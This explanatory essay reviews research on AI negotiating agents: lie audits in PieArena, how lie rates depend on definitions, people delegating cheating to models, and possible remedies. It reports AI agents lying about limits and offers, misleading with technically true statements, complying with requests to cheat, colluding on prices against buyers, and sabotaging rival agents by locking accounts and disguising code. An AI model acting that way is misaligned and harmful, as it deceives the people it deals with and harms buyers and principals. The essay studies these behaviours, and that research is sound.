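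To audit the PieArena negotiations, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 each transcript and both sides' instructions, but not the models' names, and told it to quote every lie and explain why it was false. The audit counted invented facts, such as a boss who has refused a higher price, and false claims about the rules of the case or the speaker's own limits, budget or outside option. It didn't count arithmetic mistakes or vague complaints like "budget is tight". The *lie rate* is the number of lies divided by the number of messages the agent sent.

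The rate of lying depends heavily on what counts as a lie. Suppose the bike's seller would take $30, has no other buyer, and sends five messages.

| Seller's message | All false claims count | Bluffs about one's limit are excused | Misleading truths count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm asking $75." | No | No | No |
| "I can't go below $60." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Another buyer has offered me $62." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
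| "I turned down $60 last month." (True, but the brakes still worked then.) | No | No | Yes |
| "All right, $55." | No | No | No |
| Rate | 40% | 20% | 60% |

PieArena uses the standard in the second column. One of its categories covers false claims about the speaker's own position, including both price limits and outside options. If that category were left out, some invented rival offers would go uncounted, along with the bluffs that lawyers' rules permit.

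A false statement may also be a mistake. GPT-4.1 correctly calculated its own score in only 5.4% of PieArena's multi-issue negotiations, and a model this inaccurate might misstate its limit by accident. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) addresses this problem in a test where agents serve customers who are owed something. Each agent first answers a neutral question about the case, and the audit includes only cases in which the agent answers correctly. A program then accepts an alleged lie only if the quotation matches a line the agent wrote, so the judge can't rely on made-up quotations.

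Judges also disagree. When eight models audited all of PieArena's transcripts, their agreement on lies was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two people who independently checked 96 transcripts agreed better, with a correlation of 0.64 between their counts. Zhu and colleagues chose GPT-5 as the judge because its counts correlated best with the average of the two people's counts (0.755). The correlation for Claude Opus 4.5 was only 0.247.

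A high correlation doesn't show that GPT-5 found the right number of lies, since a judge that always found twice as many as people did would correlate perfectly with them. Comparisons between models are therefore safer than the rates themselves. GPT judges were slightly harsher on GPT models than other judges were, finding about six more lies per hundred messages. But no model moved more than two places in the ranking when all judgements by a model's own family were left out.

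### Which agents lied, and when

The table shows lie rates for agents without scaffolding, when they negotiated with other models.

| Model | All three cases | Cases with several issues | Price only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34% | 33% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 23% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 23% | 20% | 29% |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 8% | 35% |
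| Grok 4 | 11% | 7% | 21% |

All of the 13 models except Gemini 3 Pro lied more often when only the price was at stake, though the difference was tiny for GPT-5.2. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent haggling over price has little to offer except claims about costs, urgency and other quotes, which the other side can't check. This is plausible, but the models haggled with each other over price alone in only one case, the clearing of storm debris, and something else about that case may have encouraged lying.

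The small model o4-mini changed most, from 6% when negotiating several issues to 47% when negotiating price alone. In Shah and colleagues' house-sale test, which was also about price alone, it invented outside options more than the other models tested.

Planning notes didn't have a consistent effect on honesty. With the notes, Claude Opus 4.5's overall lying rate fell from 27% to 19%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 33% to 46%. GPT-5 lied less about price (13% instead of 29%) but more in the cases with several issues (29% instead of 20%).

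An agent can mislead without saying anything false. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five models haggle over groceries and rated how honest each agent was about its own price limit. On the paper's scale, 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true, 2 is withholding information, and 4 is helping the other side even at one's own expense. In one negotiation, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price".

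Agents that knew both sides' limits received average ratings between 1.0 and 1.3 when their opponents didn't know both. Outright lies were rare, so an audit that counted only false statements would have made these agents look fairly honest. GPT-5.2, one of the models under test, gave the ratings.

### Whether lying pays

Zhu and colleagues analysed 3,270 multi-issue deals that left both sides better off. An agent that told more lies per message than its opponent tended to win a larger share of the surplus. For a difference of one standard deviation (0.575 lies per message), the gain was 1.9 percentage points. On the bike's $50 surplus, that would be about 93 cents.

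The analysis adjusts for which models were negotiating, so the result doesn't arise simply because strong models lie more. But the lies weren't assigned at random, and the same model bargains harder in some runs than in others. When it opens aggressively and concedes little, it may both lie more and win more, even if the lies don't help.

The analysis also leaves out negotiations that failed. An agent that would otherwise win half the surplus loses the whole 1.9-point gain if its lies cause one deal in 28 to fail. The analysis covers only multi-issue cases, so it can't show whether lying helps in price haggling, where most models lied more.

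The models' overall results don't suggest that they need to lie to do well. Grok 4.1 Fast won 55.3% of the surplus across the three cases with a lie rate of 18%, slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro won with a lie rate of 40%. GPT-5.2 lied three times as often as Grok 4 and won only about half the surplus.

Lying didn't seem to harm an agent's reputation much either. GPT-5.2, acting as a second judge, read each transcript and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct. The average of the five scores is meant to show how suitable an agent would be for repeat business. GPT-5.2 itself had the highest average, 64, and Gemini 3 Pro was close behind. Grok 3 Mini, which had the lowest lie rate in both types of case, had the lowest average, 56.

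This is less surprising given that the reputation judge didn't see the agents' private instructions. Like a real counterpart, it could detect a contradiction or a threat but not a consistent lie about a budget. An agent's reputation among the people it deals with may therefore be a poor measure of its honesty.

Agents with better reputations than their opponents won less, by 1.8 points for a typical gap of about eight points in reputation scores. This doesn't prove that a good reputation leads to worse results. The judge scored the finished conversation, so an agent could have earned a high score because it gave money away. The estimated gain from lying has a similar limitation because it compares agents with equal reputation scores. Obvious deception lowers those scores, so the estimate partly excludes the losses from getting caught.

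In the grocery experiment, the agents that knew both limits misled their opponents and still won only 28% to 42% of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that these agents moved towards the ambitious offers of opponents that knew less. They also report that after reinforcement learning that rewarded profit, the agents got better deals and became less honest. When both sides had this training, the total surplus fell.

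### Whether people ask their agents to cheat

Agents may also lie because their principals want them to. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with dice in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants saw ten private die rolls and received one cent for each point reported, so inflated reports earned more. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others instructed a machine to do it.

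| How people reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were very similar. Köbis and colleagues argue that people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to spell it out. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine, without writing an instruction like "if the roll is 1, report 6" that would make it hard to deny what they wanted.

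The instruction "Get me the lowest price" is closer to the dial than to the written rule. But the dial presented profit as the alternative to accuracy, so participants had some idea of what they were giving up, whereas a person who asks for a low price may not think about honesty at all.

In the next study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't request significantly more from machines than from humans. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time, but most human agents refused, although complying would have earned them more.

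The pattern was similar when people had to declare earnings that were taxed at 35%, with the tax going to the Red Cross. Principals wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. Machines carried out about 60% of requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of requests to cheat fully.

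People also seem willing to tolerate dishonesty they didn't request. In a supplementary study, participants chose between agents after seeing how each had reported past die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A developer whose agents refused to lie could lose such customers to a less careful competitor.

These experiments involved no negotiation, and the models they tested are now old. Someone who would never misreport a die roll may consider bluffing about a price limit a normal part of bargaining, so people could well ask their AI agents for more deception in negotiations than they did here.

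### Collusion and sabotage between agents

A buyer's agent that contacts ten sellers benefits only if the sellers compete. In August 2026, Anthropic reported experiments in which three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price of 10, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

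Without the channel, the agents used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but identical prices don't prove it, because competition should also push identical sellers to the same price. The test is how far above 10 that price is. A price well above 10 can cost the buyer a lot of money even if no seller lies.

Agents may also sabotage and deceive each other when their instructions leave no deal that satisfies everyone. In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, shut down competing programs and disguised their own code as another agent's. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never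 settled, while 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

Some of those truces involved subtler manipulation. Mythos 5 agents sometimes agreed to a performance contest between the languages. In one case, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and warned itself in its private reasoning not to be seen as "metric shopping". The other two agents accepted defeat and abandoned their original instructions.

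A seller's agent could do the same by choosing which recent sales to include and then proposing their average as a fair price. PieArena's lie judge would find no false statement in this. The reputation judge might even raise the agent's score, since it is instructed to treat the use of objective criteria as a good sign.

All of these agents were Claude models with access to each other's accounts and programs, which most negotiating agents wouldn't have. The experiments are better evidence of how agents treat rivals than of how often a buyer would encounter such behaviour.

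### What the remedies cost an honest side

The easiest remedy is to tell agents not to lie. Köbis and colleagues tried three messages: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a flat ban on misreporting. They placed each message either in the system prompt or at the end of the principal's instructions. The ban at the end of the instructions reduced cheating most in both the die and tax tasks. But agents often still complied with requests to cheat, and the warnings worked much better on GPT-4 than on the newer models.

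An agent may also need to be told not to lie, since leaving out permission to lie doesn't stop it. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game about a shared environment in which agents announced their next move. Without permission to lie, 44% of their announcements turned out to be false, compared with 65% when they had permission. Some of the false announcements may have been changes of plan rather than lies.

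A useful ban on lying in bargaining would have to name the forbidden claims, such as false limits and invented offers, and let the agent decline to answer. An agent that treats revealing its limit as part of being honest could lose its principal far more than one that only stops bluffing. If only one side stops lying, PieArena's figures suggest that it would typically lose about two points of the surplus in multi-issue deals, and perhaps nothing. If both sides stop, neither has this disadvantage. However, the ban worked best in the principal's own instructions, and a principal who wants the agent to lie has no reason to put it there.

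Requiring proof would protect agents whose true claims are hard to believe. A seller with a real $60 offer could show it instead of competing with sellers who invent one. But requiring proof can also take away the privacy of honest sellers in a weak position. Suppose a seller's best other offer is equally likely to be $40, $50 or $60, and proving it takes no money or effort. The seller with $60 will show it. The buyer then expects anyone who stays silent to have $45 on average, so the seller with $50 shows hers too. The buyer can now infer that a seller who stays silent has only $40, even though she has told no lies.

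When several sources report on the same fact, an agent can compare their reports instead of demanding proof. Anthropic tested this by giving agents overlapping reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied about facts such as the speed of a road. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's decisions remained about 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Comparing sources could expose a false claim about market prices, but there is usually no second source for the lowest price a seller would take.

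One remedy is to reveal one's limit, which helped the side that did so in the grocery experiment. When neither side knew the other's limit, sellers won 46% to 60% of the surplus, depending on the model. When only the seller's limit was known, the seller's share rose to between 62% and 68%. Buyers also gained when only their limit was known. When both limits were known, the split was close to even.

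This evidence is not enough to justify telling a real seller to announce her lowest price. The researchers put the true limits into the agents' prompts, so the other side had no reason to suspect a bluff. The result also depended on informed agents failing to use the information they had. A buyer's agent trained to maximise profit might offer just a cent more than the seller's limit.

An independent auditor could check an agent's claims without revealing its price limit to the other side. The auditor would need the transcript and the principal's instructions. The PieArena lie judge had both, but the reputation judge did not. Honest principals would have to trust the auditor with their price limits, and some would have to answer false accusations because judges disagree about what counts as a lie.
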